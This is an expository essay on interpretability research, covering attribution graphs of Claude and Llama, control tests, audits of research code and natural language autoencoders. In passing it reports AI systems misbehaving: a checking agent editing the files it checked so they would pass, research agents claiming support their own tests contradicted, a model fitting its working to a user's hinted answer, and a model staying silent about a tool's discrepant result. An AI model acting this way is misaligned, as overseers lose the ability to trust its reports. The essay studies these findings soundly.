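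They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Someone who thinks that a timer shuts off the water 90 seconds after each flush may predict correctly when Dana's cistern will stop filling. This explanation is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because the cistern uses a float rather than a timer.

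The best-known accounts of circuits come from the AI company Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to prompts ranging from a rhyme to a medical question. These accounts resemble medical case reports, which can show that a disease sometimes takes a certain course, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs and acknowledge that the cases they chose are a biased sample.

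### From Dallas to Austin

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". It could get there by identifying the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph and sorted its features into labelled groups. "Say Austin", for instance, is a group of features that make the model more likely to output that word. The main paths are:

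- Dallas → Texas → say Austin
- capital → say a capital → say Austin

The researchers then inhibited each group of features in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In one test, the researchers took the California features from a prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and inhibited the Texas features. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento", as the account predicts. This is good evidence that the Texas step is a cause of the answer.

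The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, which bypass Texas, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, omits the shortcut and concludes that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". If the direct connections reflect a memorised link between the two cities, "as well as" would be more accurate than "rather than".

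The change to Sacramento doesn't rule out a large role for the shortcut. Suppose the model outputs the city with the most points, and Austin gets 6 points through Texas and 2 directly from Dallas. After the swap, Sacramento gets 6 points and Austin keeps 2, so Sacramento wins. Now suppose Austin gets 4 points from each path, and the researchers activate California at twice the strength that Texas had. Sacramento wins again, by 8 points to 4, although the shortcut had supplied half of Austin's original score. The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much of the original answer depended on it.

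Removing features measures this more directly. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so with a similar prompt in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. When they set a group of neurons (the network's basic units) labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, either because of a shortcut or because other neurons also carried information about Texas.

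### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found that it does so along parallel paths. In simplified form:

- a number near 36 + a number near 60 → a sum near 92
- a number ending in 6 + a number ending in 9 → a sum ending in 5
- a sum near 92 + a sum ending in 5 → 95

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it gives the right sum, so the explanation is behaviourally faithful. But its steps don't match those in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, and learned to do sums in a separate process.

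Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. This result alone doesn't rule out carrying, since the school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, which is more informative. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carried 1, so disrupting the ones should disrupt the tens as well.

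When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 9 instead, the model answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. They warn readers not to make too much of such numbers. Someone retelling the experiment could easily keep the 98, which fits the explanation, and leave out the 91.

A citation provides better evidence that the researchers labelled the last-digit features correctly. The model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active here too, although the text contains no sum. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

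### Parallel steps in a linear story

Prose presents steps one after another, even when they happen side by side. Someone might describe the addition like this:

> First the model estimates the sum. Then it works out the last digit. Finally it puts the two together.

This sounds like a causal chain, so a reader could reasonably expect the model to lose the last digit if it can't make the estimate. In the experiments, suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes did not affect the last-digit path. Replacing "then" with "at the same time" would prevent this misreading. Readers can probably follow the more complicated structure, since they seem to remember even simple stories as networks rather than chains.

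A simple account can also leave out whole paths. Ameisen and colleagues describe three main paths for the addition, one for the last digit and two that estimate the sum with different precision. Anthropic's summary describes only two, one rough and one exact. The omission is harmless for most readers, but it would matter to someone predicting what happens when the rough path fails.

A linear story can include a step that never happened. In one prompt, a user asked the model to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "BOMB", and explain how to make one. In the graph, each initial contributes to the output separately. The model doesn't combine them into the concept of a bomb before writing the word, although the obvious story is that it deciphered the word and then answered the question. The separate contributions also help explain why the model had about a 10% chance of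 writing a near miss such as "BOMBO".

Listing causes in a sentence also hides their relative strength. When Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient's symptoms to the model, features for the complication preeclampsia became active, although the prompt didn't name it. In the graph, the pregnancy had by far the strongest influence, followed by the blood pressure. A sentence saying that the pregnancy, high blood pressure, headache, pain and liver results all pointed to preeclampsia would be true but would leave out this ranking.

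### What gets lost between the model and the text

A published account of a circuit is several steps removed from the model, and each step can lose information:

| Step | What the researchers do | What may get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | Train a more readable network to imitate part of the model | Anything it imitates badly or does by a different mechanism |
| Error nodes | Add corrections so that the two models' outputs match | Where the corrections come from and what they mean |
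| Fixed attention | Copy the original model's attention patterns | Why information moved from one word to another |
| Pruning | Remove features and connections with little influence | The combined effect of many small influences |
| Grouping and labelling | Sort similar features by hand and name each group | Differences between the features in a group |
| Choice of cases | Publish the prompts that led to some insight | The prompts that did not |

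The replacement model is needed because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. It replaces the neurons with features, which are easier to label. In tests on a small language model, using a sample of prompts that excluded the easiest ones, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original for 50% of prompts.

The researchers add error nodes, which correct the remaining differences on the prompt they want to study. The corrected replacement's outputs then match the original model's exactly on that prompt, but it may still reach them in a different way. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that leads back to one stops there. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through features, and the other 39% started at error nodes.

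Sometimes the error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request to write malware even though the user had scrambled its letters. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal to the words that caused it, because almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes.

Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers simplify it further for publication. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that indicate a maths problem. They also left readers to judge whether the groups of features make sense. The measurements therefore don't cover the diagrams and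 prose that most people will see.

Addition is an unusually good test of feature labels, because researchers can check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues found many mistakes in the labels they had given these features based on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be even less reliable for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal, where no such check exists.

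Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They report that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases, their account covers only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their narratives also nearly always leave out part of the mechanism.

The published accounts come from the quarter of attempts that the researchers found satisfying, so the figure doesn't mean that a published account has a 25% chance of being right. Some of those accounts could still be wrong, because "satisfying" describes the researchers' own sense of understanding, which is why they needed a separate test.

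### What the interventions test

The researchers' main defence against the charge of telling plausible stories is the intervention experiment. They change features in the original model, not the replacement, and they label and group the features before measuring the effects. The account of Dallas could have failed this test, because if the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer without helping to cause it, replacing them with California features would not have made the model answer Sacramento.

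Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically. They used the graphs to predict how much removing one feature would affect another, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the graphs are informative but far from exact.

Several details weaken the individual tests. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, and often choose the layer of the network where the change has the greatest effect. Some changes are also far outside the normal range. For example, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength to make the model produce a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym. This shows that the features can change the output when strongly activated, but not that they have so large an effect at their usual strength.

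Some agreement with the graph is also automatic. The method holds activity fixed in the layers where the researchers intervene, so direct effects within those layers have to match the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output, where a match isn't guaranteed.

The evidence is weaker for long causal chains than for single links. One layer after an intervention, the replacement model and the original respond similarly, but the differences grow with each further layer. An account might be right about each link in a chain and still be wrong about how the first step affects the last.

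An intervention tests only the causes named in an account, so swapping Texas for California would give the same result whether or not the account mentioned the shortcut. Interventions alone also can't show whether the same method would find a convincing circuit in a random network, or whether a rival circuit would pass the same tests.

### Adding the missing attention

A language model uses attention to bring information from earlier words to the one it is processing. The graphs from March 2025 showed what information moved, but not why it came from one word rather than another. In one prompt, somebody loves visiting Aunt Sally, and the next sentence breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph correctly showed that the model continued with "Sally" because it had attended to the earlier "Sally", but this explains very little without the reason it attended to that word.

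Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. They split the score that determines how strongly one word attends to another into contributions from pairs of features:

contribution of a pair = activity of the feature at the current word × activity of the feature at the earlier word × how well the two match

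Adding up all the pairs, along with some terms for constants and errors, gives the score.

In the Aunt Sally example, the researchers found two stages. The first "Aunt" gives "Sally" a feature that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", the model has features that match names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular, so it attends to "Sally". When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from this matching, the model suggested common names for aunts instead.

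The same method supported an earlier guess about multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, the model attends to the option that carries features for a correct answer. When Kamath and colleagues moved those features to a wrong option, the model chose that option. They couldn't fully trace how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid some of the inputs.

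In another case, the researchers' first explanation was probably wrong. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected it to recall the colour of bananas and compare that with the colour in the question, which is how a person might describe doing it, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some parts of the attention mechanism respond when the colour and the fruit match, and others respond when they don't. Swapping "yellow" features for "red" ones in the inputs to these parts changed the answer from yes to no.

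The first explanation is simple and causal. A writer could have used it to fill the gap the earlier graphs left, and readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

A full explanation would also include why the model did not attend to other words, since more attention to one word leaves less for the others. The new method provides some of this information, but researchers have to look for it by hand. The account of Aunt Sally also leaves out word order, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

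Other researchers have made similar additions. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, published *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, which describes a version by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that includes attention as a separate type of node. The site has also published a Dallas graph that includes attention.

### "Plans" and "thinks"

Many descriptions of circuits turn the model into a character, although a process account doesn't need one. The best-known example concerns a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second line, written by the model, ends in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and they call this planning.

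The researchers use "plans" in a sense that an experiment could refute. A model that plans should represent a possible ending in advance, and that representation should affect the words leading up to the ending. Both predictions held. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in that word 70% of the time. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they studied, so "the model plans its rhymes" is too general.

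To most readers, "plans" also suggests an intention, which none of these experiments tested. "Thinks" is vaguer still, because it is hard to say what result would show that the model had the features but wasn't thinking. Anthropic puts the word in quotation marks in one place in its summary, but elsewhere writes without them that the model "thinks of possible rhyming words in advance".

Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as "skeptical of user requests by default". In the graph, features for being unable to answer are active whenever a user asks something, unless features for a familiar name or topic suppress them. A mechanism can be on by default without having an attitude such as skepticism, as with the inlet valve of a cistern, which is open unless the float holds it shut.

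Words like these are most misleading when they hide a gap in the evidence. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, and when they suggested other answers, its working changed to match. They call this motivated reasoning. The graph shows that the 0.8 depended on the suggested answer, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show why the model used the suggestion. A reader can easily assume that the model wanted to please the user, much as jurors infer motives to complete a story.

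Retelling an account can make the model more prominent as a character. One retelling on the Alignment Forum page for *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how "Claude decides on the number" a calculation should end up at and then figures out the steps. If this refers to the cosine problem, the number came from the user, and the retelling presents the model's dependence on a hint as a decision.

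Avoiding words like "plans" completely would make some accounts long and hard to read. A writer can instead define such a word when it first appears, for example by explaining that "plans" means that features for a line's possible last word are active before the line begins and influence the words in between. Readers then know which predictions follow from the word and can ignore its other associations.

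### Automatic labels

Grouping and labelling the features of a single graph takes a researcher an hour or more. Two teams have each tried to automate this with language models and to measure the quality of the labels.

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues group neurons that respond to similar words and have similar effects on the output. One language model then proposes a label for each group, and another uses only that label to predict the group's measured influences. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the measurements, so a perfect label would score 1. For eight groups from the Dallas circuit in Llama, the average scores were:

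| What the label has to predict | Expert's labels | Language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which words in the prompt influence the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| How the group influences possible next words | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Testing the predictions a label leads to is better than asking whether the label sounds right, because a plausible label can still lead to bad predictions. But Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of the language model's 20 attempts at each label, so some of the model's advantage may come from the extra attempts.

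A high score also applies only to one group of neurons, not to the whole explanation. In a study of a prompt that led Llama to give dangerous advice about pills, Arora and colleagues label one group "urgent medication reminders" in a table and "medical pronouns" in the text. They suggest that it is responsible for following instructions in general. Removing the group stopped the dangerous advice, so it clearly matters, but a reader could not learn what it does from either label.

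Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. They describe each feature in words and use GPT-5 mini to sort the descriptions into groups, which costs about 5 cents for a small graph. They tested the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using the small model Gemma 2 2B. For 97 of the questions, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. For two of the other three, it missed features for that step that were in the graph, and for the third, the graph had no such features.

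The researchers compared feature groups made by GPT-5 mini with groups made by human annotators. They had a language model read a description of a group and pick the one feature of ten that belonged to it. The model picked correctly 67% of the time for the human groups, 81% when GPT-5 mini sorted only the 50 most influential features, which gave groups of similar size, and 93% when GPT-5 mini sorted all the features.

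The last figure probably overstates the improvement. The nine wrong options came from features the annotator had left ungrouped. Human annotators grouped about 34 features per graph, so they probably left out many that were relevant. GPT-5 mini grouped about 208 and left out mostly features it had classified as irrelevant, which are easier to rule out as answers. On a second test, which used samples of text instead of descriptions of features, the human and automatic groups scored about the same.

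Both tests measure whether a group fits its description, not whether the groups form a correct causal account. Patel and colleagues point out that their method does not account for the connections between features or for each feature's layer and position in the prompt. Its labels for arithmetic were also too coarse to capture the known paths. For the Dallas-type questions, they did check the causal role of the intermediate step separately. Suppressing that step made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

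Easier labelling could reduce one kind of bias, because researchers could publish every graph in a large random sample. It could also make it easier to search for good stories. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten that looked interesting, and presented two. In one, the model being studied continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers are active although the text hasn't mentioned water. They suggest that the model is planning ahead to the name of a river. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs a separate test because the example was selected for looking interesting.

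Neither team tested its labels on human readers. The papers by Lindsey, Ameisen, Kamath and their colleagues don't compare readers of different accounts either, so they don't show whether a story-like account of a circuit helps people understand it better than a plain one.

Researchers could score such a comparison fairly easily by using interventions whose results they already know. One group could read a story in which the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then remembers the capital. Another could read a plain description of the same two steps, and a third could read a description that includes the shortcut. All three groups would then predict what happens to the answer "Austin" when researchers remove the features for Texas. Readers who know only about the two steps might expect the answer to disappear, while those who know about the shortcut should expect it only to become less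 likely, as it did in Llama.

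## Control tests and audits of explanations of models

If a plumber blames grit for Dana's faulty cistern, a useful control is to check whether the plumber also finds grit in cisterns that work. Intervention experiments on language models usually lack such a control, and they don't establish whether a rival explanation would pass the same test. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly in small networks.

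### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. If a scan covers 10,000 places and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass even if none responds to the photographs.

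Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar results from AI research. A neural network starts with random connection strengths, called weights, and learns by adjusting them. A network that still has random weights has no learned skill to explain, yet several methods produce plausible explanations of such networks:

| Method | What it produces | Result with random weights |
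|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A picture of which parts of the input mattered most | The picture can still look plausible |
| Probe | A simple classifier that reads a property, such as a word's part of speech, from internal activity | Surprisingly high accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of features, much like those in attribution graphs | Some features seem to have a clear meaning |
| Circuit search | A part of the network that reproduces the behaviour | Several incompatible circuits in small networks |
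| Causal abstraction | A match between the steps of an algorithm and parts of the network | A mathematical proof that existing methods can find such matches |

A probe can succeed on a random network because the network scrambles its input words without erasing them. A review containing "dreadful" still produces different activity from one containing "delightful", and a trained probe can detect the difference. Its success shows that the activity contains information about the review, but not that the network uses that information.

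The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights. The p-value is then:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

Méloux and colleagues compared probes trained on BERT, an early language model, with probes trained on 20 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes that told positive from negative film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

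With 20 copies, a layer of the trained model can pass at the 5% level only if it beats all of them, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. If even one copy matches or beats it by chance, the p-value rises to 0.095. BERT may therefore have learned something about sentiment despite the result for film reviews, especially since its advantage over the copies grew in the later layers. But the result shows that comparing BERT with guessing made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

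Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar. An explanation that passes it reflects something that training put into the network, but it can still describe the wrong mechanism.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

To find out whether rival explanations can pass the same tests, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had learned a logical function called XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end works like this, since it is on when exactly one switch is up. There are several ways to compute the answer, including these two:

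- At least one switch is up, and it is not the case that both are.
- The bottom switch is up and the top one is down, or the top one is up and the bottom one is down.

Both are right in all four cases, but their intermediate steps differ. A mechanistic explanation should establish which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first listed every part of it that could compute XOR on its own and found 85 such circuits. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps that fitted their activity. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

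They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the steps of each. In an intervention test, they changed the activity that supposedly represented a step and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 assignments of steps to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

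This second result matters more for published accounts of circuits, which rely mainly on interventions for support. Swapping Texas for California in the Dallas prompt is a test of the same general kind, and the XOR network shows that two different algorithms can both pass such a test.

The counts overstate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as conflicting even if both describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and they count two circuits as different if one has a single extra connection. Many of the 45,500 readings are therefore probably minor variations on others. The two algorithms, however, are conflicting accounts of what the network does.

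When the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings that explained a network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

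The implications for language models are unclear. Language models are far larger, which could increase the number of explanations, but they also use the same neurons for many tasks, which could reduce it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

Published research already contains at least one such conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task. Each team's explanation seemed valid, but their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent.

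### Whether one useful explanation is enough

Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one if it helps people predict or control the model. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so an engineer can use whichever is more convenient.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about explanations based on interventions. One team warned that an intervention can change a model's output by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Another team answered that its explanation still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model. Both could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

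The reply works as long as the rival explanations agree on every case the user cares about. Suppose the staircase light has two sets of wiring, and either can run it alone. An electrician who has traced only one set can predict perfectly when the light will be on. But if the electrician cuts that set to turn the light off for good, the light will keep working.

Researchers have found something similar in language models. In 2023 work cited by Méloux and colleagues, removing components that had seemed important did not change the model's behaviour, because other pathways also produced it. This is called the hydra effect, and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin is a milder example. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour has to find every pathway that can produce it, so an account of one sufficient circuit would not be good enough even by the pragmatic standard.

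*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve practical problems directly. This makes failure easier to notice, because researchers can see whether a method helps with the problem, but success doesn't show that the accompanying explanation of the mechanism is right.

### Rerunning the research

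Even a good control is useless if the researchers didn't run it properly or ignored the result. Readers can rarely tell, because they see only the paper's text. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent to check the code and data behind 30 pieces of interpretability research. Other AI agents had produced 20 of these for the study, of which ten were attempts to replicate known results and ten were investigations of open questions. People had written the remaining ten.

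The checking agent read the text, ran the code and answered up to 23 yes-or-no questions about each project:

| Question | Projects that failed at least one check |
|---|---|
| Coherence: do the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together? | 80% |
| Reproducibility: does the code run and give the reported results? | 93% |
| Generalisability: do the findings extend to a new model, new data or a related task? | 10% |

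In one of the serious failures, a research agent replicating a well-known circuit concluded that its results "strongly support[ed]" the hypothesis. But the circuit had kept −4.2% of the full model's performance, so on its own it slightly favoured the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues suspect that research agents sometimes rely on conclusions memorised from their training data.

Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions. In its own control test, removing the circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as removing random parts of the model. The agent still presented the circuit as important in its report, although its account had failed the test.

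Other failures have little bearing on whether an explanation is true. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66, calculated from only the first 20 examples. On the full data the correlation was 0.72, so the explanation did slightly better than reported but still failed the check. Repeating a block of code instead of writing a reusable function also counted as a failure. On average, projects failed 60% of the checks on code quality but only 13% of those on whether the results and conclusions could be replicated.

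The scoring rule also inflates the headline failure rates. A project failed on reproducibility if it failed any of 11 checks in any of three runs. If a sound project had a 98% chance of passing each check and the errors were independent, it would still be marked as failing 49% of the time (1 − 0.98^33).

The sample can't show how common these problems are in published research, because two thirds of the projects came from AI agents that the team had set up itself and the rest were a small selection of human repositories. Still, only two of the 30 projects passed every reproducibility check, so at least eight of the ten human repositories failed one or more. By the same reasoning, at least four of them failed a coherence check. One repository lacked the code for some of the experiments described in its paper, and another contained a file that would not open.

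Three of the researchers also reviewed the projects by hand, one reviewer per project, and found 87 problems. The checking agent found 67 of these and 51 others, so the reviewers missed 51 of the 138 known problems and the agent missed 20. The reviewers later rated the agent's assessments about 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own team's tool. A second, independent reviewer for each project would have better shown how many of the 51 are real and how many an ordinary reviewer would miss.

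A simpler version of the agent, which could read only the final report, agreed with the reviewers on 85% of the coherence checks. It agreed on 26% of the reproducibility checks, compared with 81% for the full version. An attentive reader can therefore judge fairly well whether a report is coherent, but needs the code to judge whether its results can be reproduced.

The checking agent needs supervision too. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to them.

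### Translating internal activity into prose

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, and someone still has to label the features in the result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that produces sentences directly. One model, the verbaliser, receives the list of numbers that makes up a language model's activity at one point in a text and describes it in a few paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the numbers from those paragraphs alone.

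Training rewards the pair for reducing the difference between the original numbers and the reconstructed ones. The researchers score this as:

reconstruction score = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction / squared error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the reconstruction gives an error of 30, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

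Both models begin as copies of the model under study. At first the verbaliser produced nonsense, so the researchers gave both models preliminary training before training them on reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be tracking at the end of each, and the two models learned to write and read descriptions in this style.

Some of the resulting explanations have been supported by independent tests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the verbaliser's text mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

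In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. The researchers then made an attribution graph, which also showed an early calculation ending in 91.

The researchers also tested the method on the rhyme about the rabbit. They edited the verbaliser's description so that it referred to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This shows that some of the description is connected to what the model does next, but the experiment doesn't test each of the description's many sentences.

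### True themes and false details

The reconstruction score applies to the whole description, so it can be high even if many of the sentences are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrote that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage didn't mention. This false sentence could still help the reconstructor because it indicates that the passage is about Korean history.

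The two models could, in principle, develop a private code. If the verbaliser always wrote "carrots" when a passage was about valves, the reconstructor would learn to interpret "carrots" as "valves". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so the models don't seem to rely on hidden signals in the wording. But a false detail can survive all of these changes, since the chronicle, for example, has the same name in a French description.

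To measure how often the descriptions were false, the researchers had another language model compare them with the text Opus 4.6 read. The text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, but only 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most unsupported claims were still related to the subject. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as the reconstruction score improved.

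Independent researchers then tested how much the descriptions depend on the guesses used in the preliminary training. They trained two autoencoders for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one with ordinary guesses and the other with guesses that were false on purpose:

| Guesses used at the start | Reconstruction score | Claims judged true after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

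The two scores are almost identical, although one autoencoder's claims were true about ten times as often as the other's. Reconstruction training also reduced the share of the first autoencoder's claims that were true, which was 21% at the start.

A small true part of each description may account for most of the score. Even the deliberately false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text scored 0.67. In another experiment, the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess, and the sentence disappeared early in training. Reconstruction training evidently removes statements that carry no information about the activity, but it can keep false statements that do.

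These rates come from a small model with little training data, and they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the judges were different. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. Both sets of results show that the reconstruction score is a poor indicator of whether the claims are true.

All of these rates are for claims about text the model had read, and anyone can check these claims against the text. Researchers are more interested in claims about the model itself, such as that it treats a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its answer. Nobody can look up whether those claims are true, so how often they are false is unknown.

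Fraser-Taliente and colleagues approached the problem indirectly by rewriting test prompts to be more realistic. The descriptions then mentioned testing no more often than before. In 50 ordinary coding conversations, the method flagged only two, both about designing tests. They conclude that the method can compare sets of conversations but can't measure how strongly a model "believes" it is being tested. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but it doesn't establish whether any single sentence in a description is true.

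They advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text, and checking important claims with another method. Recurring claims were true more often. Removing a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average, so this can't show whether a particular claim is true.

Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's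 internal activity directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic has already used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them.

The measured error rates don't rule out using descriptions in audits. A description can help even if most of its details are wrong, provided that it leads people to the right conversations and they check what it says. In one experiment, AI agents tried to find the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behavior. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the underlying cause more often than agents without one, even when they had no access to the model's training data, but they did not identify significantly more of the model's individual bad habits.

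### Matching claims to evidence

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like the result of a clinical trial. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error over those questions. If several do about equally well, the researchers should report all of them, or at least say how uncertain the choice is. For the XOR network, they should report that at least two algorithms fit.

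Asking more questions can distinguish explanations that otherwise look equally good. Two explanations of the staircase light may give the same predictions for every position of the switches but different predictions for what happens when someone cuts a particular wire. The disadvantage is that each new type of question requires more experiments.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw up a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider two of them essential, namely that the explanation makes testable predictions and that it identifies a chain of causes. For choosing between explanations that meet both requirements, they give the most weight to three others:

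- **Simplicity.** The explanation needs few parts or a short description.
- **Fruitfulness.** It predicts results that nobody knew when they proposed it.
- **Being hard to vary.** Nobody can improve it with a small change.

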